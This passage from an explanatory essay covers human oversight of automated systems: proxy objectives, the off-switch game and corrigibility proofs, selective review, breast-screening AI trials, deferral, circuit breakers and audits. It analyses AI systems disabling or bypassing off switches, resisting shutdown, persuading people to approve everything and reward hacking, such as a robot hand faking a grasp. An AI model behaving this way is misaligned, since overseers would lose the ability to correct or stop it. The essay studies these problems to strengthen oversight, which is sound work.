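The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. The simulations do not account for eligibility rules and other administrative reasons a patient did not enrol. Doctors may also have looked for the patients who would benefit most from a nurse's help, who aren't always those with the most conditions. Even so, it is hard to argue that their review corrected the objective.

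Doctors were badly placed to notice the bias because they see one patient at a time, and it only becomes obvious when somebody compares thousands of Black and White patients with the same score. The tool also determined whom the doctors considered, since it didn't prompt them to look at a patient it put below the 55th percentile, even if that patient was sick.

### When a person can correct the objective

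Goodhart's law still applies when people are in charge of a target. A teacher who changes her pupils' grades raises the class average without teaching them anything. The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a general law that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Economists study similar conflicts as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the design of AI objectives as a closely related problem. The software company that He and colleagues studied reached its target for merged code while reviewing a smaller share of that code.

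People have an advantage over a simple scoring model because they usually know why the target exists. A loan officer told to reduce early missed payments will realise that refusing everybody would defeat the purpose. She also can't search through millions of possible lending rules for the one with the best figures. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much these failures matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so a person's weaker optimisation provides some protection. But if the officer's bonus depends on early missed payments, she has a reason to refuse good applicants anyway, and her review then reinforces the same faulty objective.

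Even a careful reviewer can't notice the harm if they see only the proxy. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health tools, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted costs. A tool can do very well on that test even if it is bad at identifying patients' health needs. Some checks on language models have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training verifier with a panel of three stronger models that apply the same rubric. The comparison can reveal that the verifier is too lenient, but neither the verifier nor the panel will catch something important that the rubric omits.

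Asking people for more feedback doesn't always help, because their feedback can be a proxy too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The raters watched short video clips, so they rewarded the appearance of a grasp. More ratings of the same clips would have made the hand better at appearing to hold the ball, whereas a second camera angle or a sensor in the fingers would have shown that it was empty. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this kind of error because they treat the large reward model's preferences as the truth.

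People corrected the objective in the health case after the researchers contacted the company that made the tool. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost prediction with an index that combined cost and health, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

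The researchers succeeded where the doctors had not because they had a separate measure of illness and compared whole groups of patients instead of single cases. They also worked with people who could change what the tool predicted, while a doctor could only decide about the patient in front of her. The tool predicted yearly costs, so it changed slowly enough for people to study it. These conditions are close to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where the person has to see the omitted attributes and update the objective in time.

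The new index is still a proxy, since a count of chronic conditions doesn't show how much pain a patient is in or whether a nurse could help. Somebody will also have to check this index against other evidence.

The lender has more in common with the hospital than with the website. An officer who reads each application may spot an applicant who plans to live on savings for the twelve months the model's objective covers and will then have no way to repay. She can refuse that loan, but she can't tell whether the model approves hundreds of others like it. To find out, the lender has to follow its loans well past the first year and compare borrowers the model rated equally. It then has to give the results to someone who can change the objective. A small team could do this once or twice a year, whether or not officers approve each loan.

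## When should a machine defer to a person who makes mistakes?

The software in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model pursues its proxy as if it were the goal, so letting somebody stop it can only lower its score. Designers could instead build a machine that treats its objective as an uncertain estimate of what a person wants. Such a machine has a reason to defer, leaving a decision to a person instead of acting. Whether deferring improves the result depends on how often the machine and the person are wrong, and on how serious their mistakes are.

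### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A machine could take an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine is designed to maximise the value to the person, and asking does not itself reduce that value.

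The game is a response to an argument that Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine can't achieve its objective while it is off, so one that is certain of its objective may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

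Suppose the person never makes a mistake. They allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so deferral is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Without the person, the machine has to choose between acting and stopping before it knows *U*, and the better choice is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The value of deferring is therefore

*V* = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

*V* is never negative. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average must be at least the larger of E[*U*] and 0. *V* is strictly positive whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Statisticians use the same reasoning to show that free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average.

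The person's answer is useful only because it depends on *U*. If the off switch let the action through with a fixed probability *q*, regardless of *U*, waiting would be worth *q*E[*U*]. That is never more than the value of the better option between acting and stopping.

### Adding human error

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 7 on average, because the judge blocks every harmful action.

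Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. They allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a harmful one with probability *e*, so deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is better than acting if *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so someone only slightly better than a coin toss would improve the result.

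A stronger system might propose a harmful action only 2 per cent of the time. Acting yields 9.4 and deferring yields 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. The table also shows the same system with a possible loss of 200 instead of 20.

| System | Acting | Deferring | Deferring if the person errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
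|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (30% harmful, loss of 20) | 1.0 | 7 − 13*e* | 5.7 | 46% |
| Strong (2% harmful, loss of 20) | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | 8.8 | 4% |
| Strong (2% harmful, loss of 200) | 5.8 | 9.8 − 13.8*e* | 8.4 | 29% |

The same person, with the same skill, makes the weak system much better and the strong one worse. They can help only by blocking harmful actions, and the strong system proposes few of these. It also proposes more good actions that the person could block by mistake. This could explain part of the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where adding people reduced performance on tasks that the AI did better than people.

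A larger possible loss makes each correct veto more valuable, so checking the strong system is worthwhile again in the last row. This holds until the loss reaches 490, when the average value of acting is zero. Above that, a machine working alone should do nothing, so the person's job becomes picking out the actions worth the risk. In this example, it is never worth asking someone who errs half the time or more.

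Waiting for an answer also reduces the payoff. If the loss is 20 and each request reduces the payoff by 0.5 through delay, deferring yields 6.5 − 13*e* for the weak system and 9.3 − 10.2*e* for the strong one, where *e* is the person's error rate. The weak system should still defer if the person errs less than about 42 per cent of the time, but the strong system now does better acting without asking, even if the person never errs.

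### When the two kinds of error differ

A single error rate can mislead, because people may be much better at recognising good actions than harmful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) shows that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case.

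Let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *G* its gain if good and *L* its loss if bad. Let *f* be the share of good actions that the person wrongly blocks, *m* the share of harmful ones that they miss, and *c* the cost of asking. Deferring is better than acting exactly when

(1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *m*) > *pGf* + *c*.

The left side is the harm the person prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when they block good actions, plus the loss caused by asking them.

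A reviewer who approves nearly everything might block 1 per cent of good actions and miss 80 per cent of harmful ones. Anthropic's testers missed an even larger share of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. With the strong system and a loss of 20, this reviewer prevents harm worth 0.08 per action but loses benefits worth 0.098, so the checking does slightly more harm than good even if it costs nothing. Yet the reviewer is wrong in fewer than 3 per cent of all cases, which looks acceptable against the 4 per cent limit in the table. An organisation therefore has to measure the two kinds of error separately to know whether its reviewers help.

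### How unsure the machine should be

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *U* is the action's worth, e is the mathematical constant and a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, the person blocks an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time but allows one worth −20 about 2 per cent of the time.

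If the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, there is a simple rule for when to defer to this person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

With *β* = 5 and *σ* = 10, the limit is 10. A machine that expects an action to be worth 8 should ask, and one that expects 12 should act. If the machine learns more and its uncertainty, *σ*, halves to 5, the limit drops to 2.5, and the range in which it defers shrinks to a quarter of its former width.

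A machine with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its task, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly. But a machine with unjustified certainty would also ignore a competent adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not use machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty.

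Designers can also make a machine too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less valuable to the person, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. A robot that asks only when it has real doubts would be much better, although its owner would no longer have a chance to stop every action.

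They also show that the result can fail when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose one action is worth −1, another is worth +1, and 100 rounds remain. The machine proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. The machine gains more by staying on, doing nothing for the rest of that round and proposing the other action in the next. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a person who says "shut down" when "wait" was available must think that nothing else is worth trying. This works only if the machine believes that the person chooses correctly between "wait" and "shut down".

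### Obedience and inferred preferences

So far the machine has learned only from one answer to one proposal. A machine that works with someone for months could learn what they want from all their past instructions, and might then serve them better by not following the latest one.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this with a repeated game. In each round a person orders the machine to take an action, and the machine either obeys or does something else. Each action has several features, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. The machine has to infer the weights from the orders. Its "autonomy advantage" is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered:

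Δ = E[*R*(machine's action) − *R*(ordered action)].

A machine that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. If a machine's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of the orders so far, its advantage is never negative, because it could always choose to obey. The best machine always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

The machine gains by averaging out the person's errors, much as Goldberg's equations averaged out errors in clinicians' judgements. In the game, the machine eventually gains more when the person is less reliable, but it learns more slowly because each order is less informative.

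All of this assumes that the machine's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features in which they removed some features from the machine's model. The machine then disobeyed too often, and could leave its owner worse off than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The machine obeyed more than it needed to, but its owner was still better off than with a machine that always obeyed.

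The lender could have this problem. Suppose an officer refuses some applicants because a relative seems to be pressuring them to borrow. If the model has data only on income and debts, these refusals will look like random mistakes, and it will learn to approve the loans. It will override more of the officer's refusals if the officer protects such applicants consistently.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees, and for each one works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. They recommend estimating by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable. With this method, a machine with the right features should nearly always agree with an order considered alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations,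 this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

Even a person who gives perfect orders may not reveal their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is the best choice under two different goals, a machine that sees a person take it can't be certain which goal is right. A loan officer who refuses a heavily indebted applicant might be protecting the lender's money or protecting the applicant, and the two goals could call for opposite decisions on the next application.

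### Carey's objection

An off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the theorems exclude these cases by assuming the machine has correct beliefs about how the person's preferences work.

In Carey's example, a safe action yields 1. A risky action yields 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the person knows. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine scores the −50 as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it scores both outcomes above the safe one. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95 per cent can yield at most 2 each, or 1.9 on average, so no instructions from the person can prevent an overall loss.

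Adding an ordinary off switch to this game changes nothing. The faulty machine puts the action's value at either 2 or 54, both better than shutting down, so no answer from the person could give it a reason to stop. In the earlier formula, *V* is zero because the machine assigns zero probability to a negative *U*.

Hard-coding the machine to shut down on command helps. The person can order the safe action and press the switch if the machine disobeys, which gives a value of 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But this fails if the machine can find a route on which the switch doesn't work. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly offsets what the machine gives up by shutting down works if avoiding the switch has a small disadvantage for the machine, but fails if it has a small benefit.

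Carey also shows how the test by Milli and colleagues could miss a fault. Suppose the machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time.

Gleave replies that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. That is true, but fragility matters more here because people most need an off switch when the rest of the system is faulty. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the machine's objective or beliefs were wrong. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not show how to build it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result also requires the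 machine to be already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. In practice, the machine may know things the person can't see. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the machine's best choice can then be to bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

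In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether its code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the value of running it.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
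| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user can't tell from the request which code the machine has. A user on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while one on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The machine does better if it runs old code at once and asks only about new code. Old code yields +3 or −1. New code would crash on version 1.0, so that user blocks it and the payoff is 0, while the user on version 2.0 gets +5. The average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Running old code without asking is safe because the worst outcome is only −1, and it makes the question more informative because a user who is asked can infer that the code is new.

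If the machine could tell the user which code it had, the user could make the right decision every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, or can learn it from the other, it can safely make all the decisions. A coding agent that explains precisely what a command will do is therefore a better candidate for human approval than one that shows only the command, provided the user reads and understands the explanation.

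Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the best machine defers less when the person has somewhat more information or the machine can send a slightly longer message. In one, the user learns the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the machine now runs one type of code without asking. Their examples are small and artificial, and they say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

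A rational user who approves code they can't inspect will sometimes approve the wrong code, so the error rate *e* in the earlier example depends on what the machine tells people as well as on how careful they are.

### What the models leave out

In the original game the machine can't affect the person's judgement, but a real system can describe its proposal misleadingly. If it persuades the person to approve everything, the weak system in the example yields 1 instead of 7, the same as if it acted alone, while the records show that a person approved every action. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work in which machines have an incentive to tamper with what people observe, or learn to present flawed work as good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes truthfulness a separate requirement for this reason. It also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people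 are logically independent, so a machine can do either without the other.

The game has only one person, with one value of *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this person could stand for the whole human race, but people disagree with each other. A loan might be worth +10 to the applicant and −20 to the lender. Even if both judged their own interests perfectly, they would give the machine opposite answers. The theory doesn't determine which of them should hold the off switch.

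Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each defer to a person when working alone may stop deferring when they work together. This doesn't happen if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the values of their separate actions, but that is a narrow case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the machine can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the absence of other sources to the two better-known conditions for deference, which are that the machine's uncertainty is accurate and that the person's interventions are reasonably rational.

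The condition about uncertainty is the hardest to check from inside the system, because the machine uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer. Suppose the weak system uses the strong system's 2 per cent chance of harm instead of its own 30 per cent, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.4 for acting and 8.8 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 1 for acting and 5.7 for deferring. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and the estimate is wrong. Somebody else has to measure how often the machine's actions turn out badly, including those it took without deferring.

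## Can people keep control without approving every decision?

An organisation can use selective review, sending only some cases, usually the uncertain or costly ones, to a person. Suppose the lender's model decides 10,000 applications. It is wrong on 1 per cent of the 9,000 easy ones and 20 per cent of the other 1,000, perhaps from people with short credit records. Each wrong decision costs $1,000 and each review by an officer costs $10. The officers correct 60 per cent of the model's errors but overturn 2 per cent of its correct decisions.

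| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 290 | $290,000 | $0 | $290,000 |
| Review everything | 310.2 | $310,200 | $100,000 | $410,200 |
| Review only the hard cases | 186 | $186,000 | $10,000 | $196,000 |

Reviewing every application leaves more errors than reviewing none. On the easy applications, the officers correct 54 errors but overturn about 178 correct decisions, so reviewing them would do harm even if it were free. On the hard ones, they correct 120 errors and overturn only 16 correct decisions.

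Let *p* be the model's chance of error on a particular application. A review saves 0.6*p* × $1,000 on average by correcting errors. It costs 0.02(1 − *p*) × $1,000 in spoiled decisions, plus $10 for the officer's time. Review is therefore worthwhile if

600*p* > 20(1 − *p*) + 10, or *p* > 30/620 ≈ 4.8 per cent.

The general formula for the threshold is (*s* + *r*/*C*) / (*f* + *s*), where *f* is the share of errors that reviewers fix, *s* is the share of correct decisions they spoil, *r* is the cost of a review and *C* is the cost of an error. Raising the cost of an error to $10,000 would lower the threshold to 3.4 per cent, but it would never fall below 3.2 per cent however costly errors became, because the officers' own mistakes would cost more too. At the original error cost, halving the share of correct decisions they spoil would lower the threshold to 3.3 per cent.

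### When the model misjudges its own errors

The lender has only the model's estimate of *p*, which is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 5 per cent of the decisions with an estimated 5 per cent chance of error are wrong. If the model's estimate for the hard applications is 4 per cent when the true figure is 20 per cent, every application falls below the threshold, nobody reviews any of them, and the lender again loses $290,000.

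That mistake is fairly easy to fix, because the model still ranks the hard applications as riskier. The lender could check a sample, find the true error rate and adjust the scores. If the scores can't distinguish hard applications from easy ones, adjusting them won't help. Sending 1,000 applications to officers at random would cost $302,020 in total, which is worse than no review.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes using experts' judgements to set the rule for releasing an AI's answers, instead of trusting the scores another AI gives them. One AI writes an answer, another scores it, and the first can revise it until it passes. Before an organisation uses the system, experts mark a sample of passing answers as right or wrong. The organisation adopts a release rule only if the marks give strong evidence that the rule's error rate is below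 a chosen limit. With a 5 per cent limit and a single candidate rule, 59 correct answers in a row would be enough for 95 per cent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Testing many rules at once requires more evidence, since one could pass by luck.

On questions about financial reports, the share of answers the system could release without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent as experts marked more answers. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 per cent error limit or released at most 1.3 per cent of answers. People still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions, and the guarantee holds only while the AI and the mix of questions stay the same.

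### Breast screening

The main real-world test of selective review is in breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan.

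*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan themselves. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, from 109,692 to 61,248. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group screened without AI, with almost no difference in false alarms.

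Finding more cancers doesn't show that screening works better, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher, and the interval's upper limit is just within that margin.

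The 12 per cent difference in interval cancers does not show that AI prevents them, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Hernström and colleagues found that most of them were small invasive cancers and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade early growths, which is some evidence that the extra detection was useful.

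MASAI tested removing the second reader from most cases, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. Scans that the software failed to process went to standard reading. The AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### What arbitration did to the AI's findings

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people read each mammogram, and other readers arbitrate if the two disagree. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall a woman for tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system as the second reader on old scans from 50,000 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate.

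After arbitration, one reader and the AI did about as well as two readers. They caught 49.2 per cent of cancers, compared with 48.0 per cent for two readers, and correctly cleared 96.8 per cent of healthy women, compared with 96.5 per cent. The detection rates look low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later.

Before arbitration, the AI seemed to help detect cancers much earlier. The AI or the first reader had flagged 34 per cent of the cancers found at the next screening round, while two human readers had flagged 13 per cent. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8 and 5.5 per cent. The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had missed. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had not marked it correctly, so following its advice might not have led to a diagnosis.

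But the arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall, which a count of errors does not measure. Arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, although Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40 per cent. Google made the AI and employed some of the researchers.

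### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a system in which AI clears low-risk scans by itself. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the researchers put all 31,301 women's scans through both standard double reading and the AI system. The AI cleared 19,917 scans with scores of 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

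The AI route found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, and needed 64 per cent fewer readings. It also recalled 14.8 per cent more women, well outside the trial's 5 per cent margin. Standard reading found 11 cancers among the scans the AI had cleared. Finding them took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer, so radiologists might do more good spending that time on other patients.

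This is good evidence about the number of cancers each route finds, but it doesn't show what happens to women whose scans nobody reads. Radiologists read every scan through the standard route, so they could still recall a woman whom the AI had cleared. For the same reason, the trial couldn't measure how many interval cancers there would have been if the AI route had been used alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for further study of the legal and safety issues.

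The saving in staff time may also be smaller than it looks. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated that halving the readings in Norway's programme would free only 4.5 per cent of radiologists' time at its breast centres. A reading takes about a minute, while assessing a woman after a recall takes about an hour. On those figures, the extra recalls in the Spanish trial would use up about a third of the time saved on reading.

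Results from one programme may not carry over to another. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI working alone. On average, the AI had an 89 per cent chance of scoring a scan with cancer higher than one without, but in a new setting that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 96 per cent. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort scans, but not to replace radiologists, and that each programme should test it locally first.

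### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence ignores how good the person is at each kind of case. Research on learning to defer, including early papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), trains a system to decide which cases to keep and which to hand over, using data on both the model's and the person's accuracy. If the person decides the cases they receive, handing one over pays when

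*m(x)* − *h(x)* > *r*/*C*,

where *m(x)* and *h(x)* are the model's and the person's chances of error on case *x*.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 20 per cent of applications from recent immigrants and the same share from people with complicated business accounts. Officers can read foreign bank records, so they are wrong on only 8 per cent of the immigrants' applications, but they are wrong on 25 per cent of those involving complicated business accounts. A confidence threshold would send both groups to officers, while a system that had learned to defer would send only the immigrants' applications. But to train that system, the lender would need reliable outcomes for cases that officers had decided, which are hard to get because of the selective labels problem. It would also have to update the system when officers left or improved.

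In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to study which cases to automate. They measured how people responded to AI predictions, without assuming a particular theory of how people think. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a human check added least in those cases.

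The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. An earlier experiment with radiologists, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), similarly found that the best arrangement would give each case either to a person or to AI, but rarely to a person with AI's help.

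This fits the meta-analyses' finding that division of labour helps, but it is hard to reconcile with MASAI, where radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks and found more cancers. MASAI didn't include a group that used AI only to sort the scans, so it can't show whether seeing the scores and marks helped. The fact-checkers may also have learned less about their AI's strengths than radiologists who use theirs every day.

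### Combining independent judgements

People and AI can also judge the same case separately and let a fixed rule combine their answers. This is mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense, with the person's judgement as one of the inputs.

Suppose the model and an officer each estimate an applicant's chance of repaying. The model's errors have a standard deviation of *a* = 10 percentage points, the officer's have one of *b* = 15, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. If neither is biased, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

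½√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*).

With no correlation this is 9.0 points, so including the less accurate officer is better than using the model alone. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 10.9, and the lender would do better to ignore the officer. A simple average helps here only if the correlation is below 0.25, though giving the officer less weight would raise that limit.

Medical diagnosis seems to be a favourable case. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study by Zöller and colleagues of more than 2,100 written cases, with over 40,000 diagnoses from doctors and five AI models. Simulated groups that combined diagnoses from both doctors and AI were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI. When the AI models were wrong, doctors often knew the right answer. The most reliable groups had several doctors, which would be expensive, and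 the study didn't involve real patients or treatment decisions.

People who see the AI's answer may lose this advantage. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model "correlation neglect", in which people treat AI advice as independent of their own information when both rest on the same evidence. An officer who has read the same credit file as the model may take its agreement as confirmation, although the agreement adds little new evidence. The paper proves that, if the overlap is severe, using AI alone is best whenever the AI is better than the person. With less overlap, the AI has to be better by some margin before using it alone is best. The lender's officers would therefore probably add more by phoning an employer than by rereading the file.

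### Hard limits and circuit breakers

Selective review is weakest when the model is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach a person. People can limit the damage by deciding in advance what the whole system may do.

The lender might set a hard limit of $3 million a day on new loans. If a corrupted data feed made the model approve everyone and staff took a week to notice, the lender would lose at most $21 million. In the lender's original figures, full automation was worse than approval by officers because it carried an extra risk of an $80 million failure. With the loss capped at $21 million under either arrangement, that extra risk would cost $1.89 million a year, less than the $5.76 million that full automation would save.

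The cap would not stop a model that slowly lent to the wrong people while staying under $3 million a day. The software that pays out the money also has to enforce the cap, whereas nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit. The limits in Zhan and colleagues' data-centre trial held. These cases show that limits can work and how they fail, but not how many accidents they prevent.

A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement looks wrong. If the lender normally approves 60 per cent of applications, chance alone would almost never push the figure above 75 per cent across 200 applications. An automatic pause at that point would catch the corrupted feed within a day. It would miss a fault that left the approval rate unchanged, such as one that approved bad applicants in place of good ones. The best-known evidence for circuit breakers is the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash,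 but that is a single event. Pausing is also safer for a lender, which can stop for an hour with little harm, than for a car in the middle of an intersection.

### Random audits

Random audits can find faults that no alarm was designed to detect, including cases where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the lender picks 200 of the 9,000 easy applications at random and has an expert examine each one closely. If the model's error rate is 1 per cent, the expert should find about two errors. If the lender investigated whenever the expert found six or more, it would have a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time, but would notice a rise in the error rate to 5 per cent about 94 per cent of the time. At $10 each, the audits would cost $2,000, and even at five times that price they would be far cheaper than reviewing all 9,000 applications.

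This assumes that the expert can recognise errors. If the expert finds only 60 per cent of them, as the officers do, an error rate of 5 per cent will look like 3 per cent. The expert also needs a measure other than the proxy objective, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues used to find the bias in the health-care tool.

Audits are bad at finding rare failures. If one disastrous decision is hidden among the 9,000, a sample of 200 has only a 2 per cent chance of including it. In the Spanish breast screening trial, standard reading found 11 cancers in 19,917 cleared scans, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about half a cancer on average. A programme that stopped reading these scans would need to track interval cancers across all its patients.

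### Staged permission and reversible actions

Staged permission means giving a system more freedom as evidence about it builds up. The lender could first run the model alongside its officers without acting on the model's results, then let it approve loans below $1,000, and raise the limit if few of those loans went bad. Cho and Sun's method similarly releases more answers as experts mark more of them.

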